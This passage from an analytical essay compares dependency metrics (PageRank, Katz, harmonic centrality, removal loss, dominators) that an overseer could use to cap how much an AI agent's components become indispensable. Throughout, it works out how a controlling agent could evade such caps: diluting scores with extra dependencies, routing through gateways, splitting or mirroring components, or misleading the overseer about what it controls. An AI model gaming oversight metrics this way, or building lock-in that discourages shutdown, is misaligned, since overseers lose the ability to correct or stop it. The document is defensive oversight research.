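| 100 direct consumers, each with ten dependencies | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Five copies, 20 consumers each | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2.7 |
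| Five functions, every consumer needs all five | 100 | 100 | 50 | 2.7 |

Katz centrality and PageRank both detect the simple gateways that direct fan-in misses, but neither detects five copies if each copy is scored separately. Katz centrality also detects inherited reliance on X. PageRank does so only if the popular product has few other suppliers, and most popular products have many.

PageRank does worse than the plain count in two of the layouts. It misses X when each consumer has ten dependencies, although X has 100 direct dependents. Even four dependencies per consumer are enough to bring X down to the limit. PageRank also misses all five pieces when X is split by function, because each consumer's contribution is divided among them. Since ordinary programs have several dependencies, an overseer could lower the limit to compensate. But the number of dependencies varies between consumers,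 so any adjustment based on the average would be too strict for some components and too lenient for others.

Diluting a score this way requires some influence over the consumers. X's controller can't normally add dependencies to another firm's software, but an agent that runs the database and also writes the thirty internal tools can add dependencies to those tools, and it might do so for ordinary reasons.

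### What the axioms imply

Mathematicians compare centrality scores by the axioms, or basic properties, that each one satisfies. Was and Skibski proved that PageRank is the only measure with all six properties below. Their version of Katz centrality includes each component's own weight, and they consider it only on graphs where the sum that defines it is finite.

| Axiom | Meaning on a dependency graph | Direct fan-in | Katz | PageRank |
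|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node Deletion | Removing a component with no arrows leaves all other scores unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge Deletion | Removing one of u's dependencies affects only components that u relied on, directly or indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge Multiplication | Duplicating all of one component's outgoing arrows changes no score | No | No | Yes |
| Edge Swap | Components with equal scores and equally many suppliers can exchange suppliers without changing any score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
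| Node Redirect | Merging two components that have the same suppliers adds their scores and changes no others | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline | A component with no arrows scores its own base weight | No | Yes | Yes |

Katz centrality fails only the Edge Multiplication axiom. *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities* (2021) covers these two measures and two related ones with seven axioms, and a different five of the seven are enough to identify each measure.

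Node Redirect, the axiom relevant to splitting, allows five copies of X with the same suppliers to be merged into one component whose score is the sum of theirs. With PageRank the sum is 5 × 2.7 = 13.5, slightly more than 12.9 because each copy has a base weight of 0.15. So an overseer who knows which copies belong together can add their scores.

Adding scores is less reliable for other kinds of splitting. When every consumer needs all five functions, the Katz scores add up to 250, five times the original, while the PageRank scores still add up to 13.5. But if the agent runs both X and the single gateway in front of it, their PageRank scores add up to 24, because the consumers' contributions count once at the gateway and again at X. A safer method is to merge the whole controlled set into one node before calculating the scores, and keep a single arrow from each outside consumer. The Katz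 score is then 50 and the PageRank score is 12.9 in all of these cases.

One claim that PageRank resists gaming rests on the Edge Multiplication axiom. Anyone can create links on the web for free, and Was and Skibski interpret the axiom as protection against pages that multiply their links to gain influence. They note that PageRank remains open to other manipulations. The protection works because each component has a fixed amount of influence to divide, but this is a drawback for a dependency limit because it lets extra dependencies dilute the score.

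PageRank fails the axioms relevant to rerouting. Palacios-Huerta and Volij, whose work Was and Skibski summarise, proposed one of these, Weak Consistency, for ranking scientific journals. It requires that if an intermediary is removed and its incoming references are passed on to the journals it cited, in proportion to its citations, no other score changes. Katz prestige, a simplified PageRank with no damping, satisfies this axiom, but ordinary PageRank fails it because some of the score is lost at every intermediary. PageRank fails two similar axioms, by Altman and Tennenholtz, for the same reason.

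Katz prestige is defined only for networks in which every node can reach every other, which rules out most dependency graphs. But in a graph without cycles, an overseer can set the damping factor to 1 and give weight only to end consumers. Each consumer then contributes a full point to X through any number of gateways, if no component on the way has another supplier. To prevent dilution as well, the overseer has to stop dividing each component's score among its suppliers, which leaves a count of paths. Counting each consumer only once, however many paths it has, turns this into reach. So the changes that make the score harder to lower also bring it closer to reach, the measure it was meant to improve on.

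### Long chains

One of the three axioms Boldi and Vigna proposed, score monotonicity, requires a component's score to rise when it gains a direct dependent. Some established measures fail this axiom. Boldi and Vigna define closeness centrality, for example, as 1 divided by the sum of the distances to the component from every node that can reach it. A component with one direct dependent scores 1, and gaining a second reduces its score to 1/2. A component could therefore fall below a limit on closeness because more systems had come to rely on it. Katz centrality satisfies the axiom, and so does PageRank as long as the new dependent has a score above zero.

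The density axiom requires a node in a tightly connected group to score higher than its counterpart in a sparse group of the same size. The size axiom compares a tightly connected group with a ring, in which each node links only to the next. It requires the members of either group to score higher than those of the other once their group is large enough. Katz centrality and PageRank satisfy the density axiom but not the size axiom. Under Katz centrality with a β of 0.5, a member of a ring scores 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1, regardless of the ring's size.

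A long line of components behaves much like the ring. If a million components form a line that ends at X, all of them rely on X, but together they add less to X's Katz score than two direct dependents would.

Distance still has a large effect in real networks, which are not lines. More than half of the 51,497 indirect dependents of the npm package co were at least five links away. If each dependent counts once, and its weight is multiplied by 0.5 for each link between it and co, then 26,000 dependents at five links add about 800 to the score, while co's 2,507 direct dependents add about 1,250.

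Of the eleven measures that Boldi and Vigna examined, only harmonic centrality satisfied all three axioms. It adds up 1/distance over all dependents, so a dependent two links away counts 1/2 and one ten links away counts 1/10. *Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* (2025) extends the result to families of scores. A score whose weights shrink exponentially with distance never satisfies the size axiom, and a score with weights of 1/distance^γ satisfies it only when γ is 1 or less.

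If a limit covers only X, the choice of weights affects how many gateways it takes to evade it. With 100 consumers, a row of three gateways would bring X's Katz score below that of a component with 25 direct consumers, and a row of four would do the same for its harmonic centrality. With 1,000 consumers, it would take six gateways for the Katz score and 48 for harmonic centrality. Nobody could pass off 48 gateways in a row as ordinary engineering, and the delay would probably make the service useless. Harmonic centrality is a better choice than Katz centrality for an overseer who insists on discounting by distance, although a single gateway still cuts the harmonic score of a component with 100 consumers from 100 to 51.

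### Scores in use on package registries

People who fund or protect open-source software use scores like these to decide which projects matter most. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) compares PageRank with a measure based on total dependents. It uses a February 2026 snapshot of PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, with 718,750 packages and about 2.07 million dependencies.

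Their measure multiplies the change in a package's maintenance score by the number of packages that depend on that package, directly or indirectly, including the package itself. The maintenance score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects recent activity on the package's code and bug reports. They simulated raising every score to 10 and lowering every score to 0. A package with a score of 8 and a count of 1,000 would have an impact of 2,000 in the first simulation and −8,000 in the second.

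Just 730 packages, or 0.10% of the total, accounted for about 80% of the modelled improvement and 82% of the deterioration. Of these, 311 had a single maintainer. The top 730 packages by PageRank included 425 of the same packages and accounted for 70% of the improvement and 85% of the deterioration. PageRank was therefore a fairly good way to find the packages whose neglect would affect the most others.

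PageRank was much worse at ordering packages across the whole registry, where its rank correlation with impact was only 0.17 for improvement and 0.28 for deterioration. An overseer setting a limit needs a reasonable ordering of the components near it, most of which won't be among the most heavily relied on. But these correlations don't isolate the difference between PageRank and a count of all dependents, because impact also depends on a package's current maintenance score. A package that already scores 0 can't deteriorate further, so its deterioration impact is zero even if half the registry relies on it.

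Tsakpinis and colleagues gave indirect dependents the same weight as direct ones, partly to avoid weights that nobody had validated. The same objection applies to a dependency limit based on Katz centrality. Whether some components pass depends on whether β is set to 0.5 or 0.85, and there seems to be no evidence for choosing either value.

The Criticality Score takes a different approach. It comes from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, and combines about ten signals of a project's activity and use into a number between 0 and 1. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* displays it on project pages and gives the formula:

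C = (1/Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ)/log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

Sᵢ is the value of signal i, such as the number of contributors, and αᵢ is its weight. Tᵢ is the threshold at which the signal counts in full, so exceeding it adds nothing. OpenSSF (2023) explains that the result is a weighted average.

According to OpenSSF's *Criticality Score* documentation, the signal for dependents has a weight of 2 and a threshold of 500,000. It counts how often other projects mention the project in their commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes. OpenSSF calls this method "hack-ish", but it works for languages such as C that have no package lists. OpenSSF (2022) acknowledges that the count can include only open-source dependents.

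This signal is close to a direct count and has the same weakness. If 100 projects each mention X once, it contributes log(101)/log(500,001), or 0.35, before weighting. If those projects switch to one gateway and only the gateway's developers mention X, it contributes 0.05. The other signals, such as the number of comments on bug reports, make the overall score fall less, but they measure how busy a project is, and Xz Utils, with its one volunteer, would not have looked busy.

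Because of the logarithm, an overseer also cannot add the scores of separate pieces to get the score of the whole. Five copies of X, each with 20 mentions, contribute 0.23 each. Their sum is 1.16, more than three times what X contributed as one component.

### Scores pushed upwards for tea rewards

Most research on gaming centrality scores is about people who want a higher score. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Lapinskas, Levi and colleagues, 2018) describes PageRank and similar rankings as famously vulnerable to spammers, who alter the web graph to promote their own pages. The paper analyses this as a game in which the ranker wants to resist spam without distorting the ranking too much.

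Something similar has happened on package registries. The tea protocol, introduced at the start of 2024, pays open-source developers in a cryptocurrency. According to Veracode's *Digital Detritus*, the protocol analyses the whole dependency graph of open-source projects and gives each project a "teaRank", which is supposed to reflect its value. A filing published by Blockworks describes teaRank as a measure of a project's importance within the software graph.

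People soon began to publish packages for the rewards. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *teaxyz causes open source software spam problems again* describes waves of packages that contained only a file with the publisher's cryptocurrency address. RubyGems, the Ruby registry, had to tighten its limits on publishing, and tea's creator, Max Howell, promised changes to the protocol. DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* cites the security firm Phylum, which found that around 70% of the more than 890,000 new npm packages published over six months were tea spam.

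The spam continued in 2025. In November, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reported over 150,000 npm packages linked to one coordinated campaign. Earlier reports had found roughly 80,000 across 18 accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*. OSV's *MAL-2025-168805* (2025), a record of one of the packages, describes scripts that generate more packages with random names and publish them automatically to raise the developer's score.

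*How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) measured the effect on npm's dependency counts and identified 71,710 fake packages, about 2% of those publicly listed. A manual check of 100 found no mistakes. Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were fakes, so an overseer who used that list to set a limit would have been looking mainly at spam. Researchers often use the same 1,000 as a sample of trustworthy packages.

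The tea case is good evidence that people will create many false dependents when a higher score earns them money. It is weaker evidence of how well teaRank itself held up, since spammers may keep publishing without earning much. It is also only indirect evidence about a dependency limit, because X's controller wants a lower score.

Fake packages are effective at raising an unprotected score, because each new package that depends only on X adds 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, to X's PageRank. A thousand of them add about 128. As with a plain count, the remedy is to ignore dependents that have no independent record of being real, which for PageRank means giving them a base weight of zero. Fakes then have no score to pass on, however their publisher arranges them.

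### Weighting by money

Payments are harder to fake than packages because someone has to spend the money. Economists often measure a supplier's importance by its sales as a share of the economy's total output. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, this share predicts how much a small change in the supplier's productivity affects total output. If a supplier with sales equal to 2% of total output becomes 1% less productive, total output falls by about 0.02%.

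Sales weights are closely related to PageRank. Acemoglu and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, modelled an economy of n industries that buy from one another. In their model, each industry's share of total sales satisfies

s(v) = α/n + (1 − α) × Σ w(u,v) × s(u),

where the sum runs over the industries u that buy from v. The labour share α is the part of each industry's costs that goes on wages, and w(u,v) is the fraction of u's spending on inputs that goes to v. This is PageRank with 1 − α as the damping factor, except that each buyer divides its influence according to what it actually spends. Was and Skibski cite earlier work that noticed the resemblance between PageRank and input–output models of this kind.

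Using actual spending prevents the dilution that affects ordinary PageRank. If X's 100 consumers pay $1,000 a month each, X's monthly sales are $100,000. If each consumer then adds nine free packages, X's sales stay the same. If X were split evenly into five copies, each would have sales of $20,000, and an overseer could add these up without checking whether the copies' consumers overlap.

Sales weights also withstand simple rerouting. Suppose the consumers switch to ten resellers, each of which collects $10,000 a month and passes all of it to X. X now has ten customers instead of 100, but it still receives $100,000 a month, even if the resellers add a 5% charge of their own. In the economists' formula, influence shrinks along a chain because real industries pay wages and pass on only part of what they receive, but a reseller that adds nothing passes on everything.

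The method fails when the price doesn't reflect how much people need the component. Xz Utils and left-pad were free, so their sales weight was zero. A database that an agent runs for its own company may have no price. A controller could also charge less to stay under a limit, although it would lose revenue.

Even an accurate market price can understate reliance. Hulten's result applies to small changes, and *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows how it can fail for large ones. The effect of a large shock depends on how easily buyers can use something else and how easily resources can move to where they are needed. Suppose an input makes up 1% of an industry's costs and half the supply disappears. Weighting by sales gives a 0.5% fall in output, but if the industry cannot work without the input and nobody can quickly produce more of it, output falls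 by 50%.

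## Removal loss: who would stop working

Removal loss is the number of end consumers that would stop working if someone withdrew a component or a whole controlled set. To measure it, the overseer makes a counterfactual comparison between the current situation and one in which only the component or set is gone. This measures the effect of removal directly, whereas what consumers pay for a component can be a poor guide to what would happen to them without it.

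To calculate removal loss, an overseer has to know what each system requires. Suppose a payroll program needs a tax service, T, and one of two databases, A or B. Its requirement is T and (A or B). Withdrawing T stops payroll, but withdrawing only A does not, because payroll can use B. The overseer marks the withdrawn components as stopped, then marks every system whose requirement is no longer met, and repeats this second step until there are no more systems to mark. The removal loss is the number of end consumers marked, excluding the controller's own.

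In a dependency graph, the arrows from payroll to T, A and B are all of the same kind, so a path to A doesn't prove that payroll needs A. Kashaf and colleagues allowed for this by excluding websites with a backup provider from their "impact" count.

### Strong dependencies in Debian

Software packages are good for studying this distinction because their maintainers record which requirements have alternatives. In Debian, a free operating system assembled from packages, the mail program postfix requires the C library and either debconf or debconf-2.0, among other things. A package can also list conflicts, which are packages it can't share a machine with.

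*Strong Dependencies between Software Components* (Abate, Boender and colleagues, 2009) uses these lists to define need more strictly. In the paper, an installation is healthy if every package in it has what it requires and no two packages conflict. Package p strongly depends on package q if at least one healthy installation contains p and every healthy installation that contains p also contains q.

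If p requires "q or r", it normally has no strong dependency on either. But if r conflicts with p, then p can only use q, and so strongly depends on it. The ordinary graph still has an arrow from p to r, although the two can never be installed on the same machine.

The impact set of a package q contains q and every package that strongly depends on it. The strong sensitivity of q is the size of this set minus 1. Its direct sensitivity, or direct fan-in, is the number of packages that mention q in their own requirements.

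Abate and colleagues tested whether a package p strongly depends on a package q with a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a healthy installation that contains p but not q. If none exists, p strongly depends on q. Testing every pair of Debian's 22,311 packages would take nearly 500 million searches, and no known method makes such searches fast in every case.

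They avoided most of this work. They first followed the requirements that have no alternatives, which are strong dependencies by definition and make up the large majority of all strong dependencies. They then found one healthy installation for each package p. Anything p strongly depends on must be in that installation, so they only had to run a search for the packages in it that they hadn't already settled. The whole calculation took about five minutes on an ordinary workstation.

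In Debian 5.0, released in February 2009, the average package had about 5 direct dependents and 36 strong ones. The two counts ranked packages similarly (rank correlation 0.93), but some packages had very few direct dependents and thousands of strong ones.

| Package | Direct dependents | Strong dependents |
|---|---|---|
| gcc-4.3-base | 43 | 20,128 |
| libc6 | 10,442 | 20,126 |
| lzma | 4 | 13,534 |
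| coreutils | 17 | 13,454 |
| ncurses-bin | 1 | 7,721 |
| libx11-data | 1 | 6,693 |

Nearly every package needs libc6, the C library, and libc6 indirectly needs gcc-4.3-base. A limit of 25 direct dependents would have flagged gcc-4.3-base, which had 43, but that count wouldn't have shown that 90% of the system can't be installed without it. Of the 30 packages with the largest gap between direct and strong dependents, the limit would have missed seven, which had 25 or fewer direct dependents but more than 6,600 strong dependents each.

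The correlation can be high despite these errors because a few exceptions hardly affect a rank correlation across 22,311 packages. If two rankings of that length agreed perfectly, except that 30 packages were at the very bottom of one and the very top of the other, their rank correlation would still be about 0.99. The ordinary correlation coefficient, which is more sensitive to extreme values, was only 0.55 for the Debian counts.

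A direct count would therefore seldom badly mislead an overseer who checked packages at random. But a controller trying to stay under a limit has a reason to seek a position like that of ncurses-bin, which has one direct dependent and thousands of indirect ones, and a good average correlation doesn't protect against that.

Abate and colleagues concluded that analysts should abandon direct counts for systems with requirements as complex as Debian's. That seems too strong when nobody is trying to evade the count, since direct counts still give a reasonable first ranking. Their own measure is also limited because it counts packages, many of which are only intermediate dependencies, and reflects what the installer requires, which may include things a program hardly uses.

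Strong sensitivity can also be too low. If p requires "q or r" and a machine has only q, p isn't in q's impact set, but removing q from that machine stops p from working until someone installs r. Abate and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the impact set as a lower bound on the packages a change could affect.

### A lower bound from dominators

Most organisations don't record which of their dependencies have alternatives. An overseer can still bound removal loss using the arrows alone. Reach is the upper bound, because it treats every supplier as essential. For a lower bound, the overseer can assume that each system works as long as any one of its suppliers does. Withdrawing X then stops a consumer only if every supply route to it passes through X.

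In graph theory, X then dominates the consumer. *Dominators in Practice* (Georgiadis et al., 2006) defines this for a graph with a root, a starting node with a path to every other node. Node w dominates node v if every path from the root to v includes w. To apply this to supply routes, the overseer reverses the arrows so that they run from supplier to consumer, and adds an artificial root with an arrow to every component that has no supplier.

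*Computing graph dominators* (2026) explains a simple way to find the dominators. A node's dominators are the node itself and whatever dominates all of the nodes with arrows into it. Suppose X supplies two gateways, G and H, and Y is an independent supplier. The dominators of G are the root, X and G, and those of H are the root, X and H. A consumer that can use G or H is dominated by the nodes on both lists, the root and X, so it stops if X does. The lists for G and Y share only the root, so a consumer that can use either of them keeps working if X stops. In a graph with cycles, the program repeats the calculation until no list changes.

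Since the dominators of any node form a chain, a program can store every node's dominators in a single tree, with each node directly below its nearest dominator. The lower limit for X is then the number of end consumers below it in the tree. Building the tree takes little computing time. *Computing graph dominators* cites a comparison of five algorithms, which all took two to five times as long as a breadth-first search, the kind used to find reach. According to *Finding Dominators via Disjoint Set Union* (2013), the tree can be computed in time proportional to the number of arrows.

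Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability* that the true loss lies between these two limits when someone cuts a single link in a graph without cycles. The result also applies to removing a component, because an overseer can redraw X as two nodes joined by one link, with X's suppliers on one side and its consumers on the other. Cutting that link has the same effect as withdrawing X.

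With a limit of 25 on removal loss, we can decide many cases from a component's reach and the number of end consumers it dominates, without checking for alternatives. X passes if its reach is 12, and fails if it dominates 40 end consumers, because those 40 have no other route. Only a component with a reach above 25 that dominates 25 or fewer end consumers needs a closer look.

The gap between the limits can be wide. A payroll program that needs both a tax service and a database stops if either is removed, but neither dominates it because it has a separate route to each. Ordinary software has many requirements like this, and in a network where alternatives are rare, reach will usually be closer to the true removal loss. Dominators give the exact loss when each system has only one supplier, or when all of a system's suppliers are interchangeable.

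Removal loss depends heavily on whether nodes can keep working without some of their inputs. Niu and colleagues simulated three families of artificial networks, first with every input essential and then with each node failing only if it lost at least half of its inputs. The average loss under the second rule was 6% to 9% of the loss under the first. In a separate test on a map of the Rio Grande's river network, where any one input was enough, removing the links with the greatest reach caused about a tenth as much loss as removing the most damaging links.

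Dominators can also be computed with the arrows in their original direction, from consumer to supplier. *The dominator tree of a dependency graph* explains that if A dominates B in a program's dependency graph, B is there only because of A. In the earlier example, removing X from the scheduling program P ends everyone's reliance on X only if P dominates X, meaning that every consumer's path to X goes through P. OCaml's *package dose3*, a set of tools for analysing packages, includes code that does this kind of calculation on strong dependencies. If many components sit between the consumers and X but none dominates it, the tree is nearly flat and there is no single place to intervene.

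### Two mirrors under one controller

Suppose 100 consumers can each use either of two databases, A or B, which are exact copies of each other. One agent runs both.

| Withdrawn | End consumers that stop |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 100 |

A and B each have a removal loss of zero, although the agent can stop all 100 consumers whenever it likes. Adding the two figures still gives zero, and combining the lists of consumers that each withdrawal would stop still gives an empty list. Reach is a better measure here, because A and B each have a reach of 100. When removal loss is calculated one component at a time, a controller can therefore bring it to zero by running a spare.

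The joint removal loss L(C) of a controlled set C is the number of end consumers outside C that work when everything is in place and stop working when all of C is removed at once. It can't be calculated from the losses of the separate components. If 100 consumers can each use either of two mirrors, A and B, removing one mirror stops none of them, but removing both stops all 100. If every consumer needed both A and B, each separate loss would be 100, and so would the joint loss.

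Failure testing has the same problem. *FastFI* (2026), a paper on testing systems built from many small services, notes that a single deliberate fault often has no visible effect because of redundancy, so testers have to try combinations of faults. The number of combinations grows very quickly, and twenty components have more than a million. An overseer who knows the controlled set needs to check only the combination that removes the whole set, because withdrawing more components can never leave more consumers working.

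### Why rerouting and splitting leave the joint loss unchanged

The table applies removal loss to the layouts from earlier sections. In all but the last two rows, every consumer needs everything it is connected to.

| Layout | Loss from one component | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 consumers call X | 100 | 100 |
| Ten outside gateways, all supplied by X | 100 | 100 |
| One popular product that needs X | 100 | 100 |
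| Five copies, 20 consumers each | 20 | 100 |
| Five functions, every consumer needs all five | 100 | 100 |
| Five copies, every consumer can use any of them | 0 | 100 |
| Ten outside gateways that can switch to an independent supplier | 0 | 0 |

Rerouting does not change removal loss, because a gateway that only forwards requests to X stops working when X does, and so do its consumers. Niu and colleagues state more generally that inserting an intermediate step into a link does not change the loss among the original outcomes. Splitting does not change removal loss either, because all the pieces are removed together.

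In the last row, the loss is zero because the gateways can work without X. Here the gateways reduce lock-in rather than just hiding it, a difference that neither direct fan-in nor reach shows. If the agent also ran the gateways, they would be part of the controlled set and the joint loss would be 100 again.

An agent under a limit on joint loss therefore has less to gain from changing the layout. It can lower the true loss by serving fewer consumers, giving them a working alternative that someone else controls, or handing over control of some of its components. An overseer worried about lock-in would want any of these changes. The agent could also mislead the overseer about what it controls or what its consumers need.

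Mistakes about who runs a component distort removal loss especially badly when the components are interchangeable. Suppose the overseer wrongly believes that another party runs one of the five copies. If each copy has its own 20 consumers, the calculated loss falls from 100 to 80. If every consumer can use any copy, it falls to 0, because the fifth copy looks like an independent fallback for everyone. The union of dependents would still be 100 in that case. An overseer who isn't sure which components belong together should keep both figures and, if the union is high but the removal loss is low, find out who runs the alternatives.

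The calculation can also go wrong when the backups themselves depend on X. Two gateways might each have the other as backup while both rely on X. If an overseer only checks that each has a supplier still marked as working, both will seem to survive the loss of X. A backup should count only if its supply can be traced back to a supplier outside the controlled set.

### Switching time and partial failure

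Whether a consumer stops working often depends on how long it has to adapt. Let s be the time a consumer needs to switch to something else, n the notice it gets before the withdrawal, and w the time it can manage without the service. The consumer counts towards the removal loss if s > n + w.

Suppose 40 of X's 100 consumers have a fallback that takes over at once. Another 35 need two weeks to switch and can wait a month. The other 25 need six months to switch and can wait only a week. If someone withdraws X without notice, 60 consumers stop on the first day, but only 25 are out for longer than they can wait. With six months' notice, the period the Pentagon set for phasing out Claude, the loss is zero. The notice period assumed in the measure should match the decision. An overseer who may have to shut down a dangerous agent overnight needs to know the loss without notice, while a company thinking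 of changing suppliers can use the loss with six months' notice.

Even when the removal loss is zero, the work of switching to a replacement can discourage a shutdown. An overseer should record the hours this takes alongside the removal loss, as a separate figure, because a sum of hours and stopped systems is hard to interpret.

Consumers can also stop working only in part, which economists account for by measuring lost output. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) estimates how much of its production a country would lose if a given firm failed. About 0.035% of firms could each affect some 23% of national production, while 99.8% each affected less than 1%. A firm's size alone did not explain its effect, and its position in the network mattered substantially.

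British regulators require financial firms to identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the service can suffer. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) extends this approach to AI. It classifies each AI component a firm relies on by its criticality, meaning how much an important service depends on it, and by its substitutability. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or manual process within its impact tolerance, and irreducible if there is no workable fallback.

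| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Plan an exit, inform the board, try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it and watch for growing importance |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

When a controller withdraws a Tier 1 component, any service that relies on it stops. A service that relies on a Tier 2 component stops only if its fallback fails, and one that relies on a Tier 3 or 4 component may lose a feature but keeps working. Shelby also recommends adding up a provider's components across services, since a firm may rely on one provider for several minor uses that would all fail together. The same reasoning applies to the joint loss of a controlled set.

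He proposes his matrix using invented examples and presents no trial of it in a real firm. The matrix is useful here mainly because it separates how much a service needs a component from how easily the firm could replace that component.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

A firm's records may list a fallback that would not work, which Shelby calls a fictional fallback. A common one is human oversight, where staff are meant to take over if the AI fails. This works only if the firm has enough staff who still know how to do the job and practise it often enough.

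One of his examples is a bank that replaces a fixed set of rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the bank has scrapped the old rules and has no other method, the model belongs in Tier 1, however the bank's register classifies it. In another example, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers but keeps a staffed call centre that could handle all the calls, so the assistant is in Tier 2. If the firm then cuts the call centre's staff to save money, the assistant moves towards Tier 1. The dependency graph doesn't change, so fan-in, reach and centrality scores stay the same while the removal loss rises.

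### What a disconnection drill can show

The most direct way to check a fallback is a disconnection drill, in which the overseer switches off a component or blocks access to it for a set time and observes what stops. Google's planned outages are an example. If a consumer stops, that is strong evidence that its current setup needs the component.

Companies can do some of this routinely. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) describes how Uber looks for fail-close dependencies, in which a service fails if one it calls fails. In a fail-open dependency, the calling service keeps working. Uber wants its critical services to have no fail-close dependencies on less important ones. Its software monitors live traffic, which includes a few trillion calls between services a day, and analyses code before release. It also runs automated tests of 47 of the most important things customers do in the app,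 while deliberately causing faults in the services behind them. When a test fails, the system identifies the pair of services involved and notifies their owners.

A consumer that keeps working during a drill may still depend on X. It may have lasted an hour on stored data that would run out in a day. A payroll program that needs X only for its year-end accounts will pass any drill held in June. Staff who know the date can prepare, and may cope for an afternoon with workarounds they couldn't keep up for a month.

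Testing consumers one at a time can also hide a shortage. Suppose all 100 consumers name the same small firm as their backup, and it has room for 30. Each passes its own drill, but if X disappears, 70 of them will have no backup. The drill should therefore disconnect every component in the controlled set, for as many consumers at once as is safe. If an agent runs two mirrors and the overseer disconnects only one, consumers can keep working through the other, and the drill will miss their reliance on the agent.

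Some services are too important to interrupt, such as those a hospital uses to treat patients. Their operators can test a copy of the system instead, although the copy may lack some of the real connections. A drill also reveals little about a component that keeps running but gives wrong answers, which Shelby considers the typical way for AI to fail. A model can keep responding on time and in the right format while its decisions get worse, and this won't trigger a fallback that starts only when the model stops responding. Removal loss has the same limitation, because it measures what a controller could do by withdrawing a component but not by changing it.

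### Cost and judgement

Measuring removal loss takes more work than counting dependents and relies more on judgment. Little of that work is computation, which took five minutes for Debian. Most of it is finding out what each consumer needs and whether its alternatives work. An overseer can use reach and dominators to limit this work to the components whose status is in doubt, and can reserve drills for those with the most at stake.

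By tracing a small sample of consumers, an overseer can identify most of the suppliers but can't reliably tell which of them matter most. Niu and colleagues traced dependencies backwards from samples of outcomes in 1,620 artificial networks. On average, they had to trace 7% of the outcomes to find 90% of the original suppliers, but 88% to reliably rank the links by how many pairs of suppliers and outcomes each one connects.

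The objection about judgement is partly right, because someone has to decide which inputs are essential. Even economists with detailed data on firms rely on opinion to do this. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) takes its list of essential inputs from a survey of experts covering 56 sectors. Shelby admits that his classification is qualitative and suggests that scoring the time and effort of switching would improve it. But a plain count also involves a judgement, and usually a worse one, because it treats every dependent as equally reliant.

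When people disagree about which consumers need X, an overseer can report the removal loss as a range. Suppose everyone agrees that 30 of X's 100 consumers need it and 50 don't, but they disagree about the other 20. The removal loss is then between 30 and 50. If the limit is 25, X exceeds it either way. If the limit is 40, the result depends on the 20 disputed consumers, so the overseer knows which ones to examine. If there is no information about which links are essential, the overseer can try different assumptions. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) does this for firms by making each link essential with a fixed probability.

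Sometimes the range will be too wide to be useful. In the Rio Grande network, Niu and colleagues found that the average loss was 97% of its maximum if a node failed on losing exactly half of its inputs, but less than 0.1% if it failed only on losing more than half. When the result depends this much on one assumption, the overseer has to find out how the consumers behave, and using the upper figure is safer until then.

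## Thresholds in law that count users or dependents

Removal loss takes time and judgement to measure, while anyone can check a count. Legislators have faced the same choice, and have attached duties to numbers of users, annual sales and the value of mergers. Some of these thresholds are old enough for economists to have studied how firms respond. The closest match to a dependent limit is in the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022), which places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large firms whose services other businesses use to reach their customers.

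### How the Digital Markets Act counts users

The DMA covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing. A gatekeeper is a firm that has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, provides an important gateway between businesses and end users, and holds an entrenched and durable position or soon will. These conditions are hard to judge, so Article 3(2) attaches numbers to them. The European Commission, which enforces the law, presumes that a firm meets all three if:

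- its annual EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its market value averaged at least €75 billion in the last year, and it provides the same service in at least three member states;
- the service had 45 million or more active end users a month in the EU in the last year, as well as 10,000 or more active business users there over the year;
- the service met both user thresholds in each of the last three years.

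A firm that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. Once the Commission receives complete information, it has 45 working days to designate the firm.

The counting rules in the DMA's annex already deal with some kinds of splitting. Each user of a service counts once, however often they use it, which resembles the union over a controlled set. A firm also can't count two services of the same kind separately mainly because they have different web addresses or serve different countries. If a firm divides a service with 60 million users into two national versions with 30 million each, they still count as one service with 60 million users. But services that people use for different purposes count separately, even if the users are the same. If the firm instead divides the service by function and each part attracts 30 million users, both parts may fall below the threshold.

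Article 13(1) also bans firms from using any means to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" a service to get round the thresholds. The Commission can still designate a firm that does this, and can demand information from a firm it suspects. The law treats all companies under common control as one undertaking, so moving part of a service to a subsidiary doesn't create a new firm to assess.

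The ban applies only to splitting done for a particular purpose, and a dependency graph cannot show that purpose. A rule that adds up everything under common control avoids this problem because motive doesn't affect the total. The ban's wording also covers only one way of evading a count, since a provider that reaches its users through other firms' products has not obviously split anything.

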